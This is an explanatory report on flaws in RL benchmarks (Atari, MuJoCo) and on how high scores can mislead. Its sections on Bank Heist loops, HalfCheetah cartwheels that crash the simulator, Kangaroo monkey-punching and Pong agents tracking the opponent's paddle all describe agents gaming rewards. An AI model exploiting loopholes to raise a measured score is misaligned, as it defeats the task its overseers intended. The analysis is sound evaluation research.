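That rule stops an agent that is stuck, but not one that keeps scoring in a loop. In Bank Heist, an agent repeatedly collected a bonus that comes back whenever the player changes level, and continued until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar behavior in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. These loops resemble the one in the CoastRunners lagoon, but the Bank Heist agent was caught in a poor local optimum, and its low score didn't make it look skilled. With a longer time limit, such a loop is more likely to outscore ordinary play that eventually ends in death.

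A bug in Asterix made good agents look bad. When the score reaches 1 million, the emulator sends a reward of minus 1 million and the total goes back to zero. Toromanoff and colleagues had an agent that played almost perfectly and passed 1 million many times before dying, yet its reported scores were scattered at random between 0 and 1 million. A weaker agent that never reached 1 million could easily have ranked above it. The researchers found the same bug in Video Pinball and Defender, and suggest watching for rewards below minus 1,000, which no game they tested gives legitimately.

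### What happened to "superhuman"

Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median human-normalized score of about 200 percent, where 100 percent is a professional tester's score. When Toromanoff and colleagues instead set 100 percent at the human world record, using the 58 games with available records, Rainbow's median was about 3 percent.

The result depends somewhat on the test rules, but the claim fails either way. Rainbow's published scores give a median of 4.2 percent. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives, the median fell to 2.61 percent. This drop of about 1.6 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules. A researcher who compares scores from papers with different rules could therefore mistake a change of rules for years of progress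 in algorithms.

The time limit mattered most in the games where Rainbow scored best. Rainbow beat the world record in no games with 5 minutes per episode, one with 30 minutes, and three with no limit. Its mean score rose from 15 to 25 percent of the world-record level, while the median hardly changed. Toromanoff and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per game for most of the suite, so small differences between these figures mean little, but a median of 3 percent is far below the world-record level.

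The world record is a severe standard because it is the best result among many players, often after hours of play, and few people could come near it. Rainbow did outscore the professional tester in a typical game, so "superhuman" is accurate in that sense. But after AlphaGo, people naturally understand the word to mean better than the best humans, which Rainbow was not.

Later agents did much better on the older scale. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the professional tester in all 57 games of the usual set. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports that some agents now reach superhuman performance after just under two hours of play, and that many researchers regard the ALE as saturated.

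Comparing these agents with world records is harder. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) and *GDI* (2021) list record-based scores for Agent57, MuZero, Go-Explore and others, and label them SABER, after Toromanoff and colleagues' benchmark. But they take the raw scores from each agent's original paper. Rainbow's scores therefore predate the retraining that cut its median by more than a third. Because the lists use SABER's world-record scale without its test rules, they probably overstate the performance of at least some agents. The agents' training also ranged from 200 million frames to over 10 billion.

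### Clipped rewards

Points differ enormously between games, which makes it hard to train one method on all of them with the same settings. DQN's designers dealt with this by clipping. During training, any reward above 1 counted as 1 and any reward below −1 counted as −1. Atari points come in whole numbers, so only the sign of the reward survives:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t r_t \qquad \text{but DQN learns from} \qquad \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathrm{clip}(r_t, -1, 1)$$

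Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping rewards makes an agent optimize how often rewards arrive, not their sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and eating a pellet is worth very little, but each counts as 1, so two pellets are worth more to the agent than one ghost. Toromanoff and colleagues describe an agent that learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. A perfect game brings one reward of 300, which clipping turns into 1, so the agent earns more clipped reward by knocking pins down one at a time.

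Clipped reward and game score are "hackable" as Skalse and colleagues define the term, meaning that an agent can increase one while decreasing the other. But published results use the unclipped score, so the Bowling agent's odd style of play just gives it a low score. Clipping mostly does harm by making agents play worse than they could, and by leading readers to think an agent failed at a task when it was pursuing a different one.

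Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art, which lets an agent learn from the full rewards by continually rescaling its learning targets. They compared it with clipping on 57 games, using Double DQN for both. Pop-Art did at least as well in 32 of them. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points, but results in individual games changed a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent began to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership and move on to the next level, as a person might, but scored less than the clipped agent, which ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Play that looks more sensible can therefore earn fewer of the game's own points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the lower score partly to both agents considering only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

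Clipping works as well as it does because of how people designed these games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size suits many Atari games. A method that relies on this may not work on problems where one large reward matters more than many small ones. *Back to Basics* describes agents trained without clipping. The Space Invaders agent hit the valuable mothership every time it appeared. The Alien agent concentrated on becoming invincible and killing enemies as they emerged, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective.

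Learning from unclipped rewards is harder, but it no longer lowers scores much. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent trained on all 57 games at once, with a median human-normalized score of 110 percent with clipping and 101 percent without it. Without Pop-Art, the same agent reached barely 60 percent with clipping and close to 0 with unclipped rewards. Agent57 and several other large agents instead learn from full rewards by compressing large values so that they don't dominate, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

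### Software defaults and the choice of games

Most researchers use the ALE through software libraries, which have different default settings. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and a library can end a training episode when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Ending it at a lost life may help the agent learn that dying is bad. Castro reports that, by default, Dopamine and Gymnasium end episodes when the game is over, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end them at the first lost life. Machado and colleagues had recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, because the number of lives is game-specific information and using it has doubtful benefit.

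Castro trained DQN both ways, with five runs for each setting, and found that the choice can change its scores a great deal. Limiting the agent to the joystick actions that have an effect in a given game can also do this, as can changing the number of frames each action lasts. Two researchers who run "DQN on Atari" with the default settings of different libraries may therefore be testing it on different problems, in which case the gap between their scores partly reflects those settings.

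The choice of games also matters. Many papers use only a subset because running every game takes a lot of computation, and the subsets vary. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets, again with five runs per game, and the ranking could change dramatically from one to another, even though Rainbow is built on DQN and is supposed to improve on it. The experiment shows that a subset can reverse a well-known ranking, but not how often the subsets in published papers do. Castro recommends reporting results game by game and relying less on averages, and also tuning a method on one set of games and comparing it on another, as Bellemare and colleagues did when they introduced the ALE.

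## Which high MuJoCo scores came from the physics engine or the reward formula?

Simulated robots have no built-in score, so the designers of each MuJoCo task had to write a reward formula. The formulas are short enough to check by hand, and doing so shows that a robot can earn a fair number of points while lying on its back or standing still.

### HalfCheetah and posture

HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and its goal is to run forward as fast as possible. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page from the organization that maintains Gymnasium, gives the reward at each step as

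$$r_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.05} - 0.1\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

Here x is the robot's position in meters, 0.05 is the length of a step in seconds, and a is the list of six joint torques, each between −1 and 1. The first term is simply forward speed in meters per second. The second is a control cost that discourages large torques, and it can never exceed 0.6 per step. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, so

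$$\text{return} = 1000 \times \text{average speed} - \text{control cost (at most 600)}$$

A return of 10,000 therefore means that the robot averaged a little over 10 meters per second and covered about 500 meters.

The HalfCheetah reward formula doesn't include posture or which part of the body touches the ground. Falling over carries no direct penalty, since the episode never ends early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a HalfCheetah that flips onto its back and pushes itself along in that position. Irpan guesses that the agent first found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so it kept falling forward, and then discovered that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. On this account, once the agent reliably landed on its back, learning to move forward from there was easier than learning to get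 up and run.

Irpan gives no score for this training run and treats it as a poor local optimum rather than a clever exploit of the reward. That seems right if the cheetah would have moved faster on its feet. But a cheetah that slides at 3 meters per second earns the same reward as one that runs at that speed with the same torques. A high HalfCheetah score is therefore evidence of running only if no other way of moving is as fast.

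The gait also depends on the physics engine. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) found that in Brax, a different engine from MuJoCo, HalfCheetah usually moves forward by pushing off its back knee instead of running on its feet. Letting each action last for more physics steps made this worse.

### Hopper and the bonus for staying upright

Hopper has one leg and three joints, and its designers wanted it to hop forward. Its reward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, is

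$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

The robot earns 1 point for every step on which it is "healthy", roughly meaning that its torso is more than 0.7 meters up and within about 11 degrees of vertical. The episode ends when the robot stops being healthy or after 1,000 steps (8 seconds), whichever comes first. The control cost subtracts at most 3 points per episode, which makes almost no difference.

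These rules make it pointless for Hopper to slide along on its back, but they also let it score without moving. Standing still for 8 seconds earns about 1,000 points, the same as hopping forward at 1 meter per second for 4 seconds and then falling over. Gymnasium's reward threshold for the task, a reference score for good performance, is 3,800, which takes an average speed of about 2.8 meters per second over the full 8 seconds. Standing still earns about a quarter of that score. The formula also doesn't reward hopping itself, so shuffling forward with an upright torso would earn the same as hopping at the same speed.

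The bonus differs between tasks, so equal scores can come from very different behavior. The table adds the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, using the reward weights the Farama Foundation lists. The table omits control and contact costs.

| Task | Upright bonus per step | Reward per step for each m/s | Episode length | Return for standing still | Average speed at a return of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
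| HalfCheetah | 0 | 1 | 50 s | 0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 8 s | 1,000 | 5.0 m/s |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 50 s | 1,000 | 5.0 m/s |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 15 s | 5,000 | 0.8 m/s |

A Humanoid that scores 6,000 is walking slowly, and five-sixths of its score comes from not falling.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that survival bonuses in the reward led a random search method to policies that made the robots stand still for 1,000 steps. The paper therefore questions whether reaching the official score thresholds for Humanoid shows that a policy has learned locomotion. When the bonus was subtracted from the reward during training, variants of the method learned all the MuJoCo locomotion tasks tested.

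Removing the bonus from training doesn't suit every method. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes training a two-legged walker in PyBullet, another physics engine, with an RL algorithm called TD3. Agents received a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step during training, and all were tested without one. Those trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the others. Those trained with no bonus tended to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 stood still. A moderate bonus can thus help an agent learn, but researchers don't have to include it in the scores they publish. Leaving it out of the test, or reporting the distance the robot covered, would distinguish moving from standing still with almost no extra work.

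### The cheetah that broke the simulator

Agents can score highly in HalfCheetah only by moving fast, and some found a way to move much faster than by running. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied a planning method called PETS. It trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move, uses them to compare many possible sequences of actions, and acts on the most promising. PETS has many hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and how far ahead to plan), which researchers usually adjust by hand.

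Zhang and colleagues automated this with four tuning methods. Random search samples settings at random, and Hyperband does the same but drops weak candidates early. Population-based training (PBT) runs many agents side by side and, every few trials, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changing some of the copies' settings. The fourth method, PBT with backtracking, can also replace poor current agents with good ones saved earlier in training. In HalfCheetah, a full training run was 300 trials of 1,000 steps each.

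In HalfCheetah, agents with automatically tuned settings earned about ten times the returns of agents with hand-tuned settings. When population-based training (PBT) tuned the settings for training the prediction networks, the five best agents averaged around 50,000. Some agents had learned to cartwheel continually, which built up far more speed than running, until the numbers inside MuJoCo overflowed and the simulation crashed. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a learning curve once a third of the agents had crashed.

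A reader can estimate an agent's average speed in meters per second from the published score alone by dividing the return by 1,000. Control costs shift this estimate by at most 0.6 meters per second. An agent with a return of 50,000 averages at least 50 meters per second, or 180 kilometers per hour, which is faster than any land animal runs. It covers 2.5 kilometers in 50 seconds from a standing start. The agents that ran normally scored around 10,000, which is about 10 meters per second.

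*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a later article by Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), gives an example of the warning MuJoCo printed, which reported an unstable simulation at 40.42 seconds, or about step 808 of 1,000. The article explains that the agent learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and then chained cartwheels together.

The case is partly a loophole in the reward and partly a simulator artifact. The cartwheel earns points because the reward formula ignores posture, and a slow cartwheel might be physically possible for such a robot. The speeds near the crash clearly depend on numerical errors in the simulator, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a bug that lets forward speed rise to infinity. It isn't clear at what speed between 10 and 50 meters per second the motion becomes physically impossible. Rerunning the same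 policies with shorter physics steps would help settle this.

Other tasks have safeguards that HalfCheetah lacks. Ant episodes end if any number describing the robot's state stops being finite, and Hopper episodes end if nearly any of these numbers goes above 100 or below -100. The DeepMind Control Suite's cheetah could still cartwheel, but its reward stops rising at 10 meters per second, so it would score no more at 50 than at 10. Gymnasium's current HalfCheetah still has no speed cap and never ends an episode early.

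### What the cartwheels did to the comparison of methods

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much tuning matters and which tuning method works best. The cartwheels make both questions harder to answer from the HalfCheetah results.

The tenfold improvement implies that the hand-tuned agents scored around 5,000. If good running is worth about 10,000, then automatic tuning roughly doubled running speed, and the rest of the gain came from cartwheels. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain in Hopper, where automatically tuned agents scored 1.5 to 2 times as much as hand-tuned ones. The gain was small in a simpler task, in which a robot arm pushes an object. The results still support the claim that tuning helps, but it improves running by much less than tenfold.

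The score can rank methods in the wrong order. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner's settings, most agents from PBT with backtracking finished near 10,000, well below the best agents from ordinary PBT. Backtracking scored lower because it kept agents from discovering the cartwheel. A cartwheel begins with a stumble, which lowers the score at first, and backtracking replaces stumbling agents with ones that run well. All the agents trained with backtracking reliably learned to run fast, so it was arguably the better method for the intended task.

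Zhang and colleagues also concluded that when PBT copies a successful agent, it is crucial to copy the data that agent has collected. Without the data, the average score of the top five agents dropped by 25 percent in the experiment that tuned the planner and by 75 percent in the one that tuned the prediction networks. But a 75 percent drop from 50,000 leaves about 12,500, not far above the score of an agent that runs normally, so the experiment may mostly have measured whether agents learned to cartwheel.

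Lambert and colleagues take the result as a sign that existing methods have a lot of unused potential. They also say that reliance on MuJoCo scores had left the field "vulnerable to being gamed", and they call for new tasks. The first point is true of collecting reward, but the result is weak evidence about running because the extra points came from a different activity.

### Faults fixed in version 5

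Faults in a simulator can also change the scores of agents that behave just as the designers intended. The MuJoCo tasks have gone through several versions since 2016, which researchers mark with labels such as Ant-v2 or Ant-v4. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announces the latest set and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the tasks. The robot models date from around 2012 and, by the foundation's own account, are not realistic. Version 5 keeps them by default but corrects a number of errors:

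| Fault | Tasks and versions affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contact forces always zero with newer MuJoCo software | Ant and Humanoid, v3 and earlier | Missing observations and no penalty for hard contacts |
| Contact penalty absent | Humanoid-v4, and Ant-v4 by default | Hard contacts cost nothing |
| Upright bonus paid on unhealthy steps | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid before v5 | Usually one undeserved bonus per fall |
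| Unequal friction on the two feet | Walker2d, v2 to v4 | The right foot slides more easily than the left |

The missing contact forces removed the most information. Contact forces describe how hard the parts of the robot's body press against the ground or each other. pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers an Ant agent observes were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0, even though the robot was standing on the ground. JamesKCS (2022) ran 10 million random actions, and all 84 values stayed at zero (*Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*). Many of them became nonzero after a switch to the older MuJoCo 1.5.

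Users who discussed the first report disagreed about what this meant for published results. One argued that scores from different MuJoCo versions cannot be compared, but that comparing two methods under the same version is still valid. The task might even be harder without the forces, because the agent has less information. Another worried that a method could lose in a paper that used MuJoCo 2.0 when it would have won under 1.5. Both points are reasonable. A comparison on the faulty Ant can be fair, but it measures how methods perform without contact forces in their observations, and someone would have to rerun the methods to learn whether their ranking changes between versions.

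The error in the upright bonus has little direct effect on scores. By default, an episode ends on the first step that counts as unhealthy, so the robot receives at most one extra bonus, worth 1 point out of a few thousand in Hopper and 5 points in Humanoid. The foundation says that correcting the error makes agents learn faster, so it may have affected training more than the final score.

The friction error is harder to dismiss because it affected the robot's body in every episode. Walker2d's two legs should be symmetrical, but according to the Farama Foundation, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 in three successive versions. A researcher who saw a trained Walker2d limp might have blamed the learning method when the cause was the unequal friction. Version 5 sets both values to 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. Scores from the older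 versions are therefore not strictly comparable with new ones.

Gym's developers slightly altered the Humanoid robot in release 0.21 without giving Humanoid-v2 or Humanoid-v3 a new version number. The documentation now warns that results from before and after that release can't be compared, so readers need to know which Gym release a paper used as well as the environment version.

Some errors also affected the extra data that researchers might use to check a score. In Ant, the control cost field sometimes held the contact cost instead, and the robot's reported position lagged one physics step behind. The lag would hardly change the distance measured over a whole episode, but the mislabeled cost could mislead anyone trying to find out where an agent's points came from.

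None of these reports describes an agent that learned to exploit the fault. The faults mainly affect comparisons between papers, where a difference in software can be mistaken for a difference between methods.

### Two Hoppers and the meaning of "can hop"

A result can also fail to carry over from one benchmark to another when neither benchmark is faulty. Voelcker and colleagues tested whether methods that succeed on Gym's Hopper also succeed on the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper. In both, a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling.

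The Control Suite's robot has an extra link in its torso and one more joint to control than Gym's. A fallen robot in the Control Suite gets no reward, but the episode continues until step 1,000, whereas a fall in Gym ends the episode. An untrained agent in the Control Suite may therefore spend most of its time on the ground with no reward to learn from.

Voelcker and colleagues first compared three methods that learn from the reward: SAC, a popular algorithm that learns directly from experience, and MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment. They ran each method with 30 random seeds on Gym's Hopper, a modified Gym version in which a fall doesn't end the episode, and the Control Suite's Hopper.

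SAC solved Gym's Hopper, and both model-based methods did as well or better. On the Control Suite's Hopper, SAC struggled and both model-based methods earned no reward. A researcher who used only Gym would conclude that learning a model is harmless and perhaps helpful, while the Control Suite results alone would suggest that it ruins performance.

Results on the modified Gym version mostly rule out the most obvious explanation, the rule about falling. SAC and ALM scored about the same there as on the standard version, and only MBPO had trouble. The Control Suite's Hopper isn't impossible for model-based methods either, since Voelcker and colleagues point out that TD-MPC2, a newer one, performs strongly on it.

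The fourth method, DIAYN, learns without any reward from the task. It learns a set of "skills" that a second network, the discriminator, can tell apart from the robot's state. In the original work on Gym's Hopper, the skills were various kinds of movement. When Voelcker and colleagues trained 20 skills on the Control Suite's Hopper, the robot mostly settled into a fixed pose within the first 50 to 100 steps. The poses were mostly distinct, as DIAYN rewards. A motionless pose is easy for the discriminator to recognize, and without early termination, nothing discouraged the agent from lying on the ground.

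DIAYN's apparent success at discovering skills is therefore partly due to Gym's rule for ending episodes. The evidence is weaker than for the other three methods because it is a visual comparison between the original videos and a new implementation of DIAYN, so differences in the code may have contributed.

The main comparison may also be unfair. All four methods first appeared in papers that used Gym, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the settings from those papers or from standard code, which may not suit other robots. They tried moderate retuning of MBPO and ALM on the Control Suite's Hopper without success, but a more thorough search might still work. Zhang and colleagues' results in Gym's Hopper suggest that such a search can matter.

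No bug or loophole produced MBPO's high score on Gym's Hopper. The score supports the claim that MBPO can train that robot under those rules, but not the broader claim that it can teach one-legged robots to hop, because it failed on the next one Voelcker and colleagues tried. The two robots have different joints and rewards, so one could call them different tasks and not expect the same ranking on both. Voelcker and colleagues reply that these differences shouldn't matter this much if both benchmarks stand for the same kind of problem. Their reply is convincing as a criticism of how researchers describe results.

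## Do high-scoring agents in Atari and Procgen follow the cues the designers meant?

Even with a sound simulator and fair rules, an agent can earn a high score without having the skill people infer from it. Many features of a game screen are correlated, so an agent that needs only one of them may rely on one the designers didn't intend. The best-known Atari example comes from Pong, one of the simplest games in the suite.

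### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, although it is natural to assume that an agent that nearly always wins is watching the ball.

The researchers noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and picks an action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball up and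 down with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 percent correlated. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

In ordinary Pong the two cues almost always agree, so an agent can score well by following either. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back, so the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the incoming ball is. With the opponent invisible, scores fell to the level of random play for both the readable agents and ordinary deep RL agents, which learn from the screen with a neural network.

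An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could lower the score of even an agent that tracks the ball. The stationary opponent is a better test because every object looks the same as before. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that agents trained with PPO averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against this opponent. PPO agents trained against it averaged 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

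Delfosse and colleagues fixed the readable agents simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. An agent can therefore win at Pong without seeing the opponent, but ordinary training gives it no reason to prefer the ball over the opponent's paddle as a cue.

### Heat maps of what an agent "looks at"

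Researchers often use saliency maps to check what an agent has learned. These heat maps highlight the areas of the screen that most influence the agent's decision. Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps for their deep Pong agents, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles. This is consistent with sensible play, but the maps show only that these areas matter to the decision, not how the agent uses them. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to plan its shots could produce much the same map as one that uses it to locate the ball.

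Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already questioned this kind of evidence. They reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that together based 46 claims about agents' behavior on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations using Toybox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that lets experimenters change the game's state, for example by moving a wall of bricks. A correct explanation should predict how such a change affects the saliency map or the agent's play.

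The first explanation concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A famous claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap through the wall that lets the ball bounce around behind it. The map did highlight the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the picture, the strength of the highlight changed with the tunnel's position. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should have responded in much the same way wherever the tunnel was. The agent they tested may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one familiar place.

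The second case was Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the map highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered only the displayed number, by holding it fixed, counting it down from 3,000, replacing it with random numbers or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was between 0.04 and 0.27.

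The Amidar agent seems to have used the score display as a cue, perhaps to keep track of its place in a memorized route. The designers did not intend the display for that purpose. Unfamiliar digits might instead have disturbed the network, although the fixed scores were ordinary numbers between 0 and 200.

Atrey and colleagues found little support for the third explanation, that the Amidar agent pays more attention to enemies as they come closer, although it looked right to people watching the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, distance and attention were at most weakly related, and when the researchers moved the enemies, the effect of distance on attention was close to zero.

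All three tests used A2C agents, so we can't tell from them how often saliency maps mislead. They do support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use the maps to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by changing the game. Delfosse and colleagues did this in Pong, and their results contradicted the natural reading of the maps.

### How to alter an Atari game

The source code of the Atari games in the ALE isn't public, so researchers can't edit a game's rules directly. *HackAtari* instead changes games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars. Setting them all to zero makes every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line.

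Some changes are harder to work out. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step, but writing to cell 21 moves the paddle. To create the opponent that stands still, the program compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier. If the ball is moving toward the agent, the program keeps writing the paddle's old height back into memory.

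The first release had 50 variants of 16 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded the set to more than 224 variants of 33 games and ran a much larger test of whether agents could cope with versions that are as easy as the original or easier. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, and a lower score in a harder game isn't evidence that the agent relied on a shortcut.

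Blüml and colleagues tested six deep RL methods on 17 games and 32 variants of those games. They chose the games because trained agents were publicly available. The methods were DQN, three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and each played 30 episodes of every version without further training. On average, every method scored substantially lower on the variants than on the original games.

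### People on the same variants

To check that the variants were easier, Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 of the games, with one variant of each. They recruited adults aged 18 to 73 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and avoided professional gamers. Each person was assigned one game, practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with the results recorded, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. Better scores earned a bonus payment.

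The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. This report uses 128, or about eight or nine people per game, because the paper doesn't explain the 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant replaces two banks with police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. These are the average scores in eight of the games, first in the original and then in the variant:

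| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | Enemies removed | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
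| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | Mountains removed | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

IMPALA held up best of the six methods, yet it lost more than 50 percent of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues calculate the loss from the score above random play:

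$$\text{change} = \frac{(\text{variant} - \text{random in variant}) - (\text{original} - \text{random in original})}{|\text{original} - \text{random in original}|}$$

In Pong, random play averages −20.6 in both versions. PPO scored 38.6 points above that in the original and 5.6 above it in the variant, a loss of about 85 percent. People scored 5.4 above random in the original and 8.4 above it in the variant, a gain of about 55 percent. The percentages make the contrast look very large, but people gained only three points and did just slightly better than PPO in the variant.

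Comparing plain scores avoids this problem. By the published averages, both PPO and IMPALA beat these casual players in 12 of the 15 original games. In the variants, IMPALA beat them in five games and PPO in two. The agents therefore lost most of their lead over people. This result is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests, but it is still striking because the changes to the games were so small.

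### How much the human comparison supports

Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variants because most agents did badly on them and because they expected people to do well, so the "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents rely on shortcuts. Among the variants they left out of the human study, PPO's score rose slightly when the Space Invaders shields moved by one pixel and when all the Breakout bricks turned red.

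People also always played the variant last, after about half an hour of practice. They were beginners, so some of their improvement probably came from getting better at the game. Fatigue would lower their scores, and Blüml and colleagues suspect it in Ms. Pac-Man, where many players were already doing slightly worse in the first recorded session than in practice. A second group that played the original twice would have separated these effects from the variant's. Practice could easily explain three points in Pong, but is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Kangaroo.

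The variants also differ in what a low score means. The Pong variant is the most informative because it separates two cues, the ball and the paddle, and changes nothing else. An agent that watched the ball would have little trouble with it.

Boxing is harder to interpret. Agents that win the original game by more than 90 points roughly draw when their boxer is changed to red, which shows that they are fragile. But their boxer is always the same color in the original game, so color is a reasonable way to tell which boxer they control, and it's a stretch to say the designers never meant players to use it.

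Kangaroo's reward also has a loophole. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, and punching monkeys on the way also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points in total than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Their deep agents reached fairly high human-normalized scores without completing the level. When they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their readable agents completed the level every time.

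If the agents earned their points by fighting, they would be expected to score zero once the monkeys are gone. But the variant is also hard for RL methods to learn. *HackAtari* reports that PPO agents trained directly on it for 10 million frames also scored zero, probably because they hardly ever reached a reward by chance. A zero is therefore consistent with an agent that never learned the rescue, but it is weak evidence of which cues the agent follows. Seaquest may be similar, since agents earn most of their points there by shooting enemies, and people presumably scored in the variant by rescuing divers.

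The most puzzling case is Freeway with the cars stopped. Crossing a road with no moving traffic is very easy, and IMPALA managed it, but DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored zero. They had never seen a car stand still, and they may have learned to time their steps by the cars' movement. Blüml and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify the cue that failed.

### Agents that see objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. Readable agents like those Delfosse and colleagues built lost the least, about 20 percent over all the variants. In 9 of the 15 games from the human study, they lost less than 30 percent.

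This approach can keep an agent from relying on color, but it doesn't change which behavior the game rewards. One PPO agent saw only a picture marking where the objects were. It scored 96 in Boxing whether or not the boxer was red, as expected, since it couldn't see colors. In Pong, its score fell from 19 to 12 when the opponent stood still, while the score of PPO on raw pixels fell from 18 to −15. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, its score fell from 8,425 to zero, like the other agents' scores.

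The comparison is imperfect because the agent that saw marked objects trained for 40 million frames, while the pixel-based agents trained for 200 million. With less training, it may have adapted less to the details of one game.

### Did an Atari score ever promise this?

A defender of the ALE could say that these tests are irrelevant because the benchmark trains and tests agents in the same game. An agent that scores 18 in Pong has in fact beaten the game's built-in opponent by 18 points. The opponent's paddle is on the screen, the rules allow the agent to look at it, and in that game its position predicts the ball's almost perfectly. An agent that uses this cue is still playing Pong, just as a chess player who studies one opponent's habits is still playing chess.

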